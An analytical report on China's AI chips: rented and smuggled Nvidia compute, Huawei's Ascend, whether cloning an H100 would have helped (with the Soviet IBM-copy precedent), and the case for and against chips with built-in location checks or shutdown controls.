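Chinese firms also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes a data centre in Malaysia that complies fully with export rules and is used by a customer logging in from Shenzhen. An analyst cited in Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) says foreign data centres supply about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese AI firms. The article also reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that this capacity would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The forecast for 2026 is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total production that year.

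The United States moved to close this route on 19 November, when a rule took effect requiring data centres abroad to have a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain kinds of access at 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832), far fewer than a leading lab needs to train a large model.

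The firms' reactions show how much they relied on rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that ByteDance was going to use. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would suffer most, because they own few data centres and would have to rent from their rivals.

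Smuggling is harder to measure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they were all in GB200 NVL72 racks, which draw 145 kilowatts per 72 GPUs, 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to almost 750,000 GPUs, though the real mix probably includes older chips.

Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that gap needn't involve any crime, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia to China counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The prices are more suspicious, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to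 $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

### Has Nvidia's share really fallen to zero?

Market researchers estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 66% in 2024 to 55% in 2025. IDC put it at 34% for the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a podcast interview in spring 2026, "In China, we have now dropped to zero." He was probably describing current sales of data-centre accelerators, which had stopped, while IDC counts a wider range of products. Nvidia's annual report also described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

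Even for data-centre chips, the statement soon stopped being true. In August, Nvidia began shipping H200s to China while still forecasting no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter. Huawei's expected $12 billion for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, so a small, tightly rationed supply of an older Nvidia chip brought in nearly as much as the whole Ascend line was expected to.

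### Fear of foreign control, or industrial policy?

The Chinese government may restrict Nvidia's chips because it fears the United States could track them or shut them down. Or it may be building up a Chinese chip industry, in which case it would favour Huawei regardless of what Nvidia put in its hardware.

The backdoor accusation and the August 2025 emphasis on government and security work both fit the first explanation, since a hidden control would do the most damage in that work. The fear has some basis, because Congress was debating built-in tracking when the regulator summoned Nvidia, and Nvidia later made location checks compulsory for some customers.

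But hidden controls do not seem to have been the government's main concern. It was discouraging purchases of the H20 ten months before the summons. Before it stopped orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, it compared the performance of Chinese and American chips. Its ban in state-funded data centres covers all foreign AI chips, whatever features they have.

China's treatment of overseas computing is even stronger evidence that industrial policy explains its choices better than fear of foreign control does. The government told firms to use Nvidia hardware abroad, where an American order can cut them off more easily than any kill switch could. When the United States restricted remote access, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. A government that mainly feared foreign control would have less reason to protect this access, although it might still prefer to keep suspect chips away from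 data inside China. Protecting it fits industrial policy, because Nvidia chips in Malaysia don't take up space in Chinese data centres that Huawei could fill.

Allowing H200s for training but not for most inference fits both explanations. If the chips were shut down, a lab would lose some training time, but services running inference on them would go offline. Ascend is also better at inference than at training, so the policy allows Nvidia chips where Ascend is weaker.

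The exclusion of the H200s in Hong Kong is hard to explain as industrial policy. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so keeping out 600,000 Nvidia chips doesn't win it any sales this year. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips are equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. The government may accept losing that much computing power to keep developers writing software for Ascend. It may also fear dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off, a risk that inspecting the chips for hidden features would not remove. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, and Nvidia halted H200 shipments in November 2026 without explanation.

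Some future events could separate the two explanations:

| Event | If officials mainly fear built-in controls | If they mainly want to build a Chinese chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| The United States requires location checks in exported chips | They restrict Nvidia further | They change little |
| Inspectors examine Nvidia's chips and firmware and find nothing | They relax the limits | They keep the limits |
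| Another country sells a fast accelerator without such controls | They let firms buy it | They restrict it too |
| Huawei makes enough chips to meet demand | They change little | They restrict Nvidia further |

The Chip Security Act could soon provide the first of these tests. The H200 would be a poor test because China already keeps most of them out. The RTX Pro 5500 would be a better one, if the act covers it. American rules allow Chinese firms to buy it, and they have ordered millions, so Chinese officials would have to decide whether the chip was still acceptable once it could report its location.

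## Would copying a Western chip have served China better?

Copying a Western chip would probably not have served China better. A copy of Nvidia's H100 would have needed a denser process than SMIC has, as well as high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei was already short of. The main attraction would have been compatibility with Nvidia's software, and several Chinese companies have gained part of that benefit without copying Nvidia's circuits. The Soviet Union copied the architecture of IBM's computers in the late 1960s for similar reasons, then struggled to make good enough parts.

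### An H100 clone and an Ascend

Suppose a Chinese company had obtained Nvidia's design files for the H100 and asked SMIC to make the chip.

| | H100 clone | Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | SMIC only, since TSMC would probably recognise the design | SMIC, plus perhaps 2.9 million diverted TSMC dies |
| HBM stacks per chip | 5 | 8 in a 910C, 4 in a 950DT, probably none in a 950PR |
| Design effort | A new layout, but little new architecture | All of it |
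| Software | Programs compiled for the H100, if the copy is exact | Programs written for CANN |
| When it matches the H100's 8-bit speed | Early 2026 at best | Early 2027, if the 960DT arrives on time |

A rough calculation shows how many wafers the clone would use:

1. The H100 has a single logic die of 814 mm², which TSMC makes on a process from its 5 nm family. That family fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3.
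2. On N+3, the same circuits would take up about 814 × 138 / 113 ≈ 990 mm².
3. That is too big for a single die, so the engineers would have to split the design into two dies of about 495 mm² and add a fast link between them, which the H100 doesn't have.
4. At the defect density used earlier for SMIC, 0.26 per square centimetre, about 28% of those dies would work. A wafer has room for about 113, so it would yield 31 good dies, or 15 clones. The same wafer would yield enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s.

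Fifteen clones running at the H100's full speed would do about 30,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while 25 Ascend 950s would do 25,000 trillion, so the clone could get about a fifth more arithmetic out of each wafer. But SMIC's process is less efficient than TSMC's, and if the clone had to run a sixth slower, it would have no advantage.

More logic dies wouldn't have helped much anyway. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but thought many would never become finished chips because there wasn't enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

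A clone would need HBM too. The Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects to go into 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 would be enough for 192,000 clones. Together, those clones would have 60% more arithmetic speed than the 950DTs but no more memory, so most of the extra speed would go unused in decode. Nvidia made one version of the H100 with HBM2E, so a clone could also have used the Korean stockpile, but Huawei was already putting those stacks in 910Cs.

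Huawei's own design has a bigger advantage in memory. The H100's memory circuits work only with HBM, whereas Huawei could design the 950PR around cheaper memory, and that chip is expected to make up about half of its output in 2026. A company with a stolen H100 design could replace the memory circuits, but that would require the kind of design work that copying was supposed to avoid.

### Redrawing the chip for SMIC

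A layout made for TSMC won't work at SMIC because its shapes are drawn to fit one foundry's grid. Even SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6, which have almost the same density, use different grids. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's lowest layer of vertical wires has three wires for every two transistor gates, while N6's has one per gate. Two layers higher, the wires are 44 nm apart on N+3 and 40 nm on N6, so a layout that follows TSMC's rules would violate SMIC's. TSMC also offers larger, faster building blocks for parts of a chip where timing is tight, but Ahmad and Wagner found only one, smaller kind in Huawei's Kirin 9030. To move a design to SMIC, engineers would have to replace every building block with SMIC's version, reroute the wires and check that signals still arrive on time. They would also have to redesign the analogue circuits that drive the memory and the links between chips, because these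 depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. The H100 would be even harder to move because its process is denser than N6.

How much work copying saves depends on what the copying company has obtained. The most useful files would be Nvidia's logic descriptions, which specify what the circuits do without fixing where they go on the chip. With those, the company could skip most of the architecture and logic design and begin with the layout. With only finished chips, it would have to photograph the die layer by layer and work out how 80 billion transistors are connected.

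If the chip's designers had scattered thousands of authorisation checks through its circuits, as one proposal suggests, anyone copying it would also have to understand the design well enough to remove them all without breaking anything else.

A clone that depended on SMIC's N+3 process also could not have appeared before late 2025, when the first N+3 chips reached the market. That was more than three years after the H100. The clone would still have been about twice as fast as a 950 at 8-bit arithmetic, but it would have lacked the 950's 4-bit arithmetic, and its makers would have had to start again to copy Blackwell.

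### The case for copying Nvidia's software

The best argument for a clone is that it could run software already written for Nvidia's chips, including the libraries Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years and the kind of code most AI researchers know how to write. The H200's high price in China suggests that buyers there value this compatibility, and DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend shows how much difficulty an unfamiliar platform can cause.

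Copying a proven architecture also reduces risk, because Nvidia's customers have already trained large models on the H100 and found many of its faults. A company designing a new accelerator can spend years and billions of dollars before learning that it put the wrong circuits on the chip.

The clone would keep this advantage only while it matched Nvidia's chips closely. Nvidia changes its GPUs' machine instructions between generations, so software that Nvidia compiles only for newer chips won't run on a copy of an old one. Nvidia's driver also loads firmware onto the GPU, and on a governed chip that firmware could be designed not to run without the security module. The clone's makers would have to alter the software to get around the check, perhaps again after every update.

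Huawei has instead tried to make its own platform more familiar by giving the 950 an Nvidia-like SIMT mode. This helps with only part of the work, because the mode doesn't cover matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a large model.

CANN has improved too, and DeepSeek's kernels now cover much of what its models need. Epoch AI describes how this could continue, with leading labs pushing the hardware hard and finding bottlenecks that Huawei can fix in software or in its next chip. Chinese labs may be unusually willing to help, because they often publish their models' designs and have few other chips to use. Nvidia built much of its lead through this kind of exchange. A clone's maker could fix its software in the same way, but any change to the hardware would make the chip less compatible with Nvidia's.

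This answers the software argument well for a company that serves a popular model, but much less well for a lab that wants to train a new kind of model, at least until a leading lab outside Huawei has trained one on Ascend.

### Licensed designs and compatible chips

Hygon, a Chinese processor company, shows how well copying can work when the original designer helps. In 2016, the American company AMD agreed to license its x86 processor technology to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. Hygon's first server processors closely followed AMD's first Zen design, with Chinese encryption standards added. They could run existing x86 software, and Hygon did not have to reverse engineer anything.

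The arrangement depended on AMD and the US government. In June 2019, the United States put Hygon and its partners on the Entity List, and AMD gave them no later designs. Hygon has since developed the technology on its own. It also sells AI accelerators that are widely thought to derive from AMD's GPUs. They use software related to ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, which has a deliberately similar programming model.

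Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have tried to make their own GPUs compatible with CUDA. Moore Threads, which a former head of Nvidia's China business founded in 2020, offers a tool that converts CUDA source code for its chips. The programmer then recompiles the code, so the chip doesn't need Nvidia's circuits or machine instructions. Code tuned for Nvidia's hardware may still run slowly until programmers retune it. Nvidia's licence also forbids using translation software to run the output of its CUDA tools on other companies' chips.

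These companies weaken the case for cloning a Western chip, since they offer some of CUDA's convenience without doing so. Compatibility hasn't solved their supply problems, though. In October 2023, the United States required foundries to get a licence before making chips for Moore Threads, and the memory shortage has pushed up MetaX's and Iluvatar CoreX's prices too. Compatibility also hasn't been enough to overtake Huawei, which by IDC's count shipped almost half of all Chinese accelerators in 2025, even though its software wasn't compatible with CUDA. Huawei is much larger and has strong state support, so its lead doesn't show that buyers prefer its CANN software.

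### Copying machines instead of chips

Huawei does copy foreign chipmaking equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, it has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to use and partly to take apart and reproduce. Its toolmaker, SiCarrier, has raised $2.8 billion, though Patel and colleagues believe that money is going into factories for Huawei.

Copying a chipmaking machine makes more sense than copying a chip, because an extra machine could relieve China's shortage of manufacturing capacity. Another working etching machine lets China process more wafers, whereas another chip design would have to share the wafers China already has.

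But owning a machine doesn't teach an engineer how to build one. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) distinguishes a product from technology, meaning the know-how to design, build, maintain and use it. An engineer who takes apart a lithography scanner may see where its lenses go, but won't learn how the supplier polished them. SiCarrier is therefore good evidence of what Huawei wants to copy, but gives much less reason to think the copying will succeed.

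### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with each other, so their users wrote much of their own software and could rarely share it. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that by 1967 Soviet leaders accepted that their earlier efforts to catch up had failed. The government decided to base a new family on IBM's design, and five East European countries joined the project, known as Ryad.

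According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), the wish to avoid risk mattered even more in the Soviet decision to copy IBM than the large supply of IBM software. V. K. Levin, who became deputy to Ryad's chief designer, gives similar reasons in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He writes that Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals, and that nobody in the country had seriously tried to write system software of comparable scope.

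Some leading Soviet designers objected. In October 1967, Viktor Glushkov and Bashir Rameev warned the ministry in charge that it would be building computers for the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. Rameev had designed his own compatible family, the Ural series, and later favoured working with the British company ICL, which offered full documentation and technical help. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* reproduces Rameev's notes of the decisive meeting in December 1969. One official estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years, or about three years for a staff of 700, while others expected it to take at least four years. The minister chose IBM anyway, after officials argued that switching to ICL would delay a project already under way.

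Malinovsky considers this decision a disaster for Soviet computing. Levin replies that the choice between IBM and ICL mattered little, because their machines were so similar. Neither account is neutral, since Malinovsky relies heavily on Rameev, who lost the argument, and Levin helped run the project.

Differences in components caused much of the trouble that followed. IBM had written its microcode, the lowest-level instructions that control a computer's circuits, for components that ran at different speeds from the Soviet ones. The microcode was therefore practically useless to Soviet engineers, who had to write their own for each of the first models. They also tried to reproduce a series of Texas Instruments chips exactly, but they couldn't match the American manufacturing process, which used gold to make the transistors switch faster. They had to add a transistor to the circuit to reach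 similar speeds. A Chinese company copying an H100 would face the same kind of problem on a much larger scale.

Copying the software took longer than expected too. An East German Ryad ran an unmodified IBM operating system, so close compatibility was possible. But Western experts cited by the CIA judged that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them.

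The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reported that Ryad was at least three years late. Moscow had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the agency expected only a few hundred. One model cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, five times as much as its rough IBM equivalent. The agency thought copying IBM was a sound idea and blamed the poor results on weak management, outdated production methods and a shortage of good components.

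By the mid-1970s, Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind Western ones. In 1980, the CIA predicted that in the late 1980s the country would still be using machines comparable to Western models from the early 1970s. Rameev's later figures, which Malinovsky reproduces, support this prediction. At the start of 1989, about half of the Soviet Union's 13,613 general-purpose computers were equivalent to foreign models from 1971 or earlier. The lag of new models varied widely. One from 1974 matched an IBM computer from 1965, while another from 1977 matched one from 1976, although these comparisons are based on little besides nominal speed.

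Copying doesn't fully explain the Soviet lag. Goodman writes that the American lead was already overwhelming by the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union was designing most of its own machines. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, admits that Ryad computers were unreliable but says the country progressed faster with the project than it would have without it. Nobody can test that claim, because the government never gave Rameev's family of computers or the ICL plan the same resources.

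### Where the Soviet parallel fails

The Ryad designers adopted the architecture of IBM's System/360 but built different circuits. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes Ryad as effectively a reverse engineering of the System/360, while Levin rejects the charge of direct copying. The disagreement is partly about what counts as copying. Moore Threads is a closer modern counterpart to Ryad than an H100 clone would be.

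IBM's software was also easier to get than Nvidia's is. IBM supplied much of the information itself, people considered it public domain, and Soviet owners of legally exported IBM machines could join a user group that exchanged programs. Nvidia keeps many of its most important libraries closed. IBM later became more closed too. In 1980 the CIA noted that IBM was moving more and more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, and expected the Soviet Union to spy on IBM to stay compatible. A company that cloned a governed chip could face this problem from the start if Nvidia put essential functions into firmware that only genuine chips would run.

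Huawei also had more to lose than the Soviet planners, who had no large, shared body of software to abandon. An Nvidia clone would have made much of Huawei's work on CANN useless.

### When copying pays

Copying works best when the copier can get the full design, has a suitable manufacturing process, and gains a lot of useful software. Hygon's first processors met all three conditions because AMD supplied the design and x86 software was widespread. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, had Qimonda's documents and an engineer who understood them. It needed no software because memory chips follow industry standards. The Ryad designers had good documentation and plenty of software to gain, but lacked matching components.

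China couldn't manufacture a clone of Nvidia's H100, and probably couldn't reproduce the design either unless someone stole Nvidia's files. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, would have been a better chip to copy. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process much closer to SMIC's, and the 80 GB version uses HBM2E memory, which China stockpiled.

But Huawei had already matched the A100's speed. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about the same as the slowest 910B. The A100's die is also larger, at 826 mm² compared with about 665 mm² for the 910B. At the defect density used above, a wafer would yield about 7 defect-free A100 dies or 14 defect-free 910B dies, although many A100 dies with defects would still be usable because Nvidia leaves about a sixth of each chip's processors switched off. A copied A100 would have had only two advantages, CUDA and about a quarter more memory bandwidth,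 and the extra bandwidth would have required another HBM stack. CUDA might have been reason enough to copy the chip for a company starting from nothing in 2023, but Huawei already had its own accelerator.

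## How much does Huawei's record tell us about what a state would do?

Huawei's record is weak evidence that a state facing governed chips would design its own accelerator instead of copying one. Huawei began Ascend before the sanctions, had no governed chip to copy, and had resources that few countries can match. Its record is much better evidence that China can produce accelerators without foreign controls in them, which matters more for chip governance.

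To get from Huawei's chips to a prediction about states, one has to accept four claims:

1. Huawei could have copied a Western accelerator.
2. It decided to design its own instead.
3. That decision reflects what the Chinese government prefers.
4. Other states under similar pressure would decide the same way.

### Could Huawei have copied?

For most of Ascend's history, Huawei had no practical way to copy a leading chip, or no reason to. Until 2020, TSMC made both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, and it would probably have noticed a copy. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's best accelerators until 2022. By then, Nvidia was moving to a denser process than SMIC's. SMIC might have managed a copy of the older A100, but the 910B already matched its rated speed.

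Stolen design files would have made copying cheaper, though perhaps not by enough to persuade Huawei to copy. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million on a 5 nm process. Saving $500 million would have amounted to only about 4% of the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. Huawei would still have had to redraw the layout for SMIC and find a supply of memory.

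Theft would help a country much more if it had a capable foundry but no experienced accelerator designers. That country would get a proven architecture and a large body of software, and might save years of work. Huawei's record therefore gives little guidance about what such a country would do.

### Was Huawei choosing between the two?

The first Ascend, the small 310, came out in 2018, a year before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. Huawei's engineers therefore chose the Da Vinci architecture while they could still use TSMC. For an experienced chip designer like Huawei, building an accelerator was a normal way to enter a new market.

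Huawei designed later models such as the 910C and 950 under sanctions, and it could have switched to copying at any point. But switching would have meant giving up much of its work on CANN and asking customers to rewrite their programs, so making these chips was mostly a decision to continue with its own designs.

Huawei also had no chip with compulsory built-in controls to copy, because no widely sold accelerator had them. Nvidia's location checks for some foreign cloud companies became compulsory only in November 2026.

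Built-in controls could indirectly make copying more attractive, though they wouldn't directly favour it over designing, since both can produce a chip without them. Chinese labs that want to run Nvidia's software can currently use smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. If smuggled chips stopped working when their licences expired, these labs would need another source of hardware that runs the same programs. A clone could meet that need better than an Ascend could, so built-in controls might lead to more copying than there has been so far.

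### Does a company's choice show what the state prefers?

Huawei has commercial reasons to avoid copying. Owning the architecture and the software lets it decide how both develop and makes it harder for customers to leave. A copied Nvidia chip would also invite lawsuits in any foreign market where Huawei tried to sell it. The Chinese government might care much less about these reasons.

The Chinese government supports both copying and original design. Its third national chip fund invested $2 billion in CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues, and CXMT's memory descends from a German design. Its ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres treats Ascend the same as Chinese GPUs built to be compatible with Nvidia's software. Patel and colleagues think China wants control of every layer of AI, from the silicon up, and a clone made at SMIC would also serve that aim.

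Still, if the government had badly wanted a clone of an Nvidia accelerator, it could have paid another company to make one if Huawei was unwilling. No such clone has come to light, which is some evidence about the state as well as about Huawei. But another company would have faced the same shortages of wafers and memory, so the government may have judged that a clone wasn't worth making.

### Would other states do the same?

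Few other states could do what China has done. A country that wants to make its own accelerators needs designers, a foundry and a supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made logic chips on processes more advanced than 7 nm. China has none of those companies, but it has SMIC, which comes close to those processes with older machines, and CXMT, which is learning to make HBM.

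| What the state has | Can it design its own accelerator? | Can it clone one? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, a foundry and some memory, like China | Yes | Yes, if it gets the design and the foundry's process is good enough |
| A foundry and memory, but few accelerator designers | Slowly | Perhaps, with stolen files and engineers who can adapt them |
| Designers, but no advanced foundry | On paper | On paper |
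| None of these | No | No |

Russia had designers but no advanced foundry. It had two lines of general-purpose processors, Elbrus and Baikal. Elbrus had its own architecture, while Baikal used licensed cores. TSMC manufactured the newest models of both and stopped supplying Russia in 2022, so the newest Elbrus chips lost their manufacturer despite their original architecture. Huawei got around the same problem by obtaining millions of dies through an intermediary, but foundries have since had more reason to check their customers.

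The Soviet Union had computer designers and factories, and it was also under Western export controls, yet in the 1960s it chose to copy IBM's architecture. This shows that a capable state under pressure won't always prefer its own design, though one case isn't enough to predict what other states would do.

Most states couldn't make either kind of chip. To avoid hardware governance, they would have to tamper with governed accelerators or buy ungoverned ones from a country that makes them.

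### A worked example in odds

A simple calculation shows why Huawei's record should change our minds only a little. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose China either prefers its own designs even when copying is practical, or would copy if it got a good chance. Before looking at Huawei, we consider these equally likely, so the odds are 1:1.

Huawei kept designing Ascends, and nobody has found a Chinese clone of an Nvidia accelerator. We estimate a 95% probability of seeing this if China prefers its own designs. If China would copy given the chance, we still estimate 80%, because it hasn't had a good chance.

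We update the odds by multiplying them by 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19. This moves them from 1:1 to 1.19:1 and raises the probability that China prefers its own designs from 50% to 54%.

The result depends on how likely we think this record would be if China were willing to copy:

| Chance of this record if China would copy | Odds multiplied by | Probability that China prefers its own designs |
|---|---|---|
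| 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% |

Someone who thinks the A100 was a real opportunity might choose 60%. A figure of 20% would make sense only if China had obtained the files for a better chip than its own, had a suitable foundry and memory, and still hadn't copied it.

Once Huawei had built a design team and a software platform around the first Ascend, the 910, the next three (the 910B, 910C and 950) were likely whatever the government thought about copying. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.19 for each of the four chips, which would bring them to about 2:1, or 67%.

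### Altered, copied and separate chips

A state could evade chip-based controls on its computing in several ways. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes tampering with governed chips from secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the controls. A manufacturer could make such chips by copying a governed chip or by using another design, as Huawei does.

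| | An owner alters a governed chip | A foundry makes a copy without the controls | A foundry makes a separate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does tamper resistance help? | Yes | A little | No |
| What does the state need for each new batch? | More foreign chips, and often more tampering | Wafers and memory | Wafers and memory |
| What else could limit it? | Inspections and a register of chips | Protecting design files, and restricting chipmaking machines and memory | Restricting chipmaking machines and memory |

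*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and could blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

This would make it hard to alter a chip and keep using it. Ansari thinks a state's laboratories could still edit or probe individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would cost too much. Copying avoids this problem because engineers remove the controls from the design once, and the foundry can then make any number of chips without them.

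An enclosure does much less to stop someone from copying the circuits. A reverse engineer who photographs a die layer by layer doesn't need the chip to work, so blown fuses hardly matter. Erasing the keys helps, because without them a copy couldn't pass as a genuine chip or decrypt firmware meant for one. If the copier has stolen the design files, it doesn't need to open the enclosure.

Scattering the controls across the chip has a similar weakness. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. Someone attacking a finished chip would have to deal with a great many blocks. But in the design files they would probably appear as 10,000 copies of the same component, so they would be fairly easy to find and replace.

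Tamper resistance doesn't matter for Ascend, because Huawei never built in the controls it would protect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would stop a country with its own chip production from making ungoverned chips. Petrie and colleagues also accept that such a state could gradually leave an international agreement this way.

China can already train AI models on its own chips, though they are slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. Huawei used about 10²⁵ operations to train Pangu Ultra on Ascends, slightly above the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A rule built into Nvidia's chips would not have affected that training run.

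Whether a state would copy chips or design its own may not matter much to policymakers. Both routes need a foundry, chipmaking machines and memory, so restrictions on those would limit both. Better protection of Nvidia's design files would make only copying harder.

### The case for governed chips

Some proponents of governed chips want them mainly to enforce export controls, while others want them to make international agreements on AI possible. Ascend is a bigger problem for one of these goals than for the other.

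Governed chips would still help export controls even if every Chinese lab could buy Ascends, because a smuggler's customer would lose the faster Nvidia chips and have to compete for Huawei's limited supply. Ansari describes a RAND report on "offline licensing", which would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND also said that researchers needed to do more work to keep such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands.

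Location checks are easier to introduce. CSIS estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers that send the pings would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It favours pings backed by physical inspections.

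CNAS argued in January 2024 that built-in controls could let the United States restrict sales less. It feared that very broad export controls would push other countries to build supply chains without American technology. It therefore suggested giving companies that added built-in controls better access to foreign markets, possibly including easier licences for lower-risk customers in China. That December, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with a defined set of security features from new export restrictions.

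CNAS also argued that only a few allied countries would need to cooperate to put controls in all cutting-edge AI chips, because those countries hold the whole supply chain. This is still roughly true of the best chips, since Ascend is years behind. But an agreement covering only the best chips would miss Huawei's, which are good enough to train large models.

An international agreement would therefore have to include China's factories. Aarne and Petrie propose registering foundries and chipmaking machines, inspecting them at random, tracking existing ungoverned chips, and testing a sample of new governed ones. If inspectors examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. None of this would work in a factory that inspectors couldn't enter or didn't know about.

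China would need a reason to accept such inspections, and it would be harder to persuade if the controls were designed in America. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. Neither side could then secretly misuse the controls through its own processor. This design might satisfy a government that mainly feared foreign control, but not one that mainly wanted to build up its own chip industry.

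Petrie and colleagues also used a simple game-theory model to ask when a state would stay in an agreement. They found that the agreement could be stable if a state that left had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the value of winning was not much more than 1.5 times that of the agreement. These limits are close to the break-even point. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1 for staying.

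A large supply of Ascends would improve China's chance of winning if it left the agreement. But Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so Ascends alone probably wouldn't bring that chance close to 75%. The agreement would become less stable if Huawei caught up.

### The case against them

Critics argue that built-in controls would drive customers away from American chips. CSIS compares the controls to the software in the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly because they worry that the United States could control it. CSIS expects chip companies in Europe and Israel to benefit, and thinks Beijing would use even limited tracking to argue for self-reliance.

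Both CSIS and Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and foreign companies advertised alternatives. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators on 3 December that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He also presented Nvidia's location tool as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, so the company now seems to object mainly to remote shutdown and compulsory hardware controls.

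The critics are probably right that some governments would pay to avoid a chip that Washington could switch off. Ansari considers remote shutdown politically speculative for the same reason. But customers can only change suppliers if another supplier has chips to sell them. Huawei can't meet demand in China and has shelved its global rollout, and European and Israeli companies would mostly need the same foreign foundries and memory makers as Nvidia. A government that bought Ascends would also depend on China for its supply.

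Ordinary export controls gave Chinese customers a reason to buy Ascend years before Nvidia required any location checks, so Ascend is not an example of built-in controls creating a competitor. It is better evidence for CNAS's worry about broad sales restrictions. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues with a similar result, in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation and lax ones let the rival evade them.

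The critics' argument could become stronger with time. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure built-in controls, and that chips with those controls would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Huawei plans to release its first Ascend with stacked logic dies in 2030, so buyers who want to avoid American controls may have a better alternative by then than they do now.
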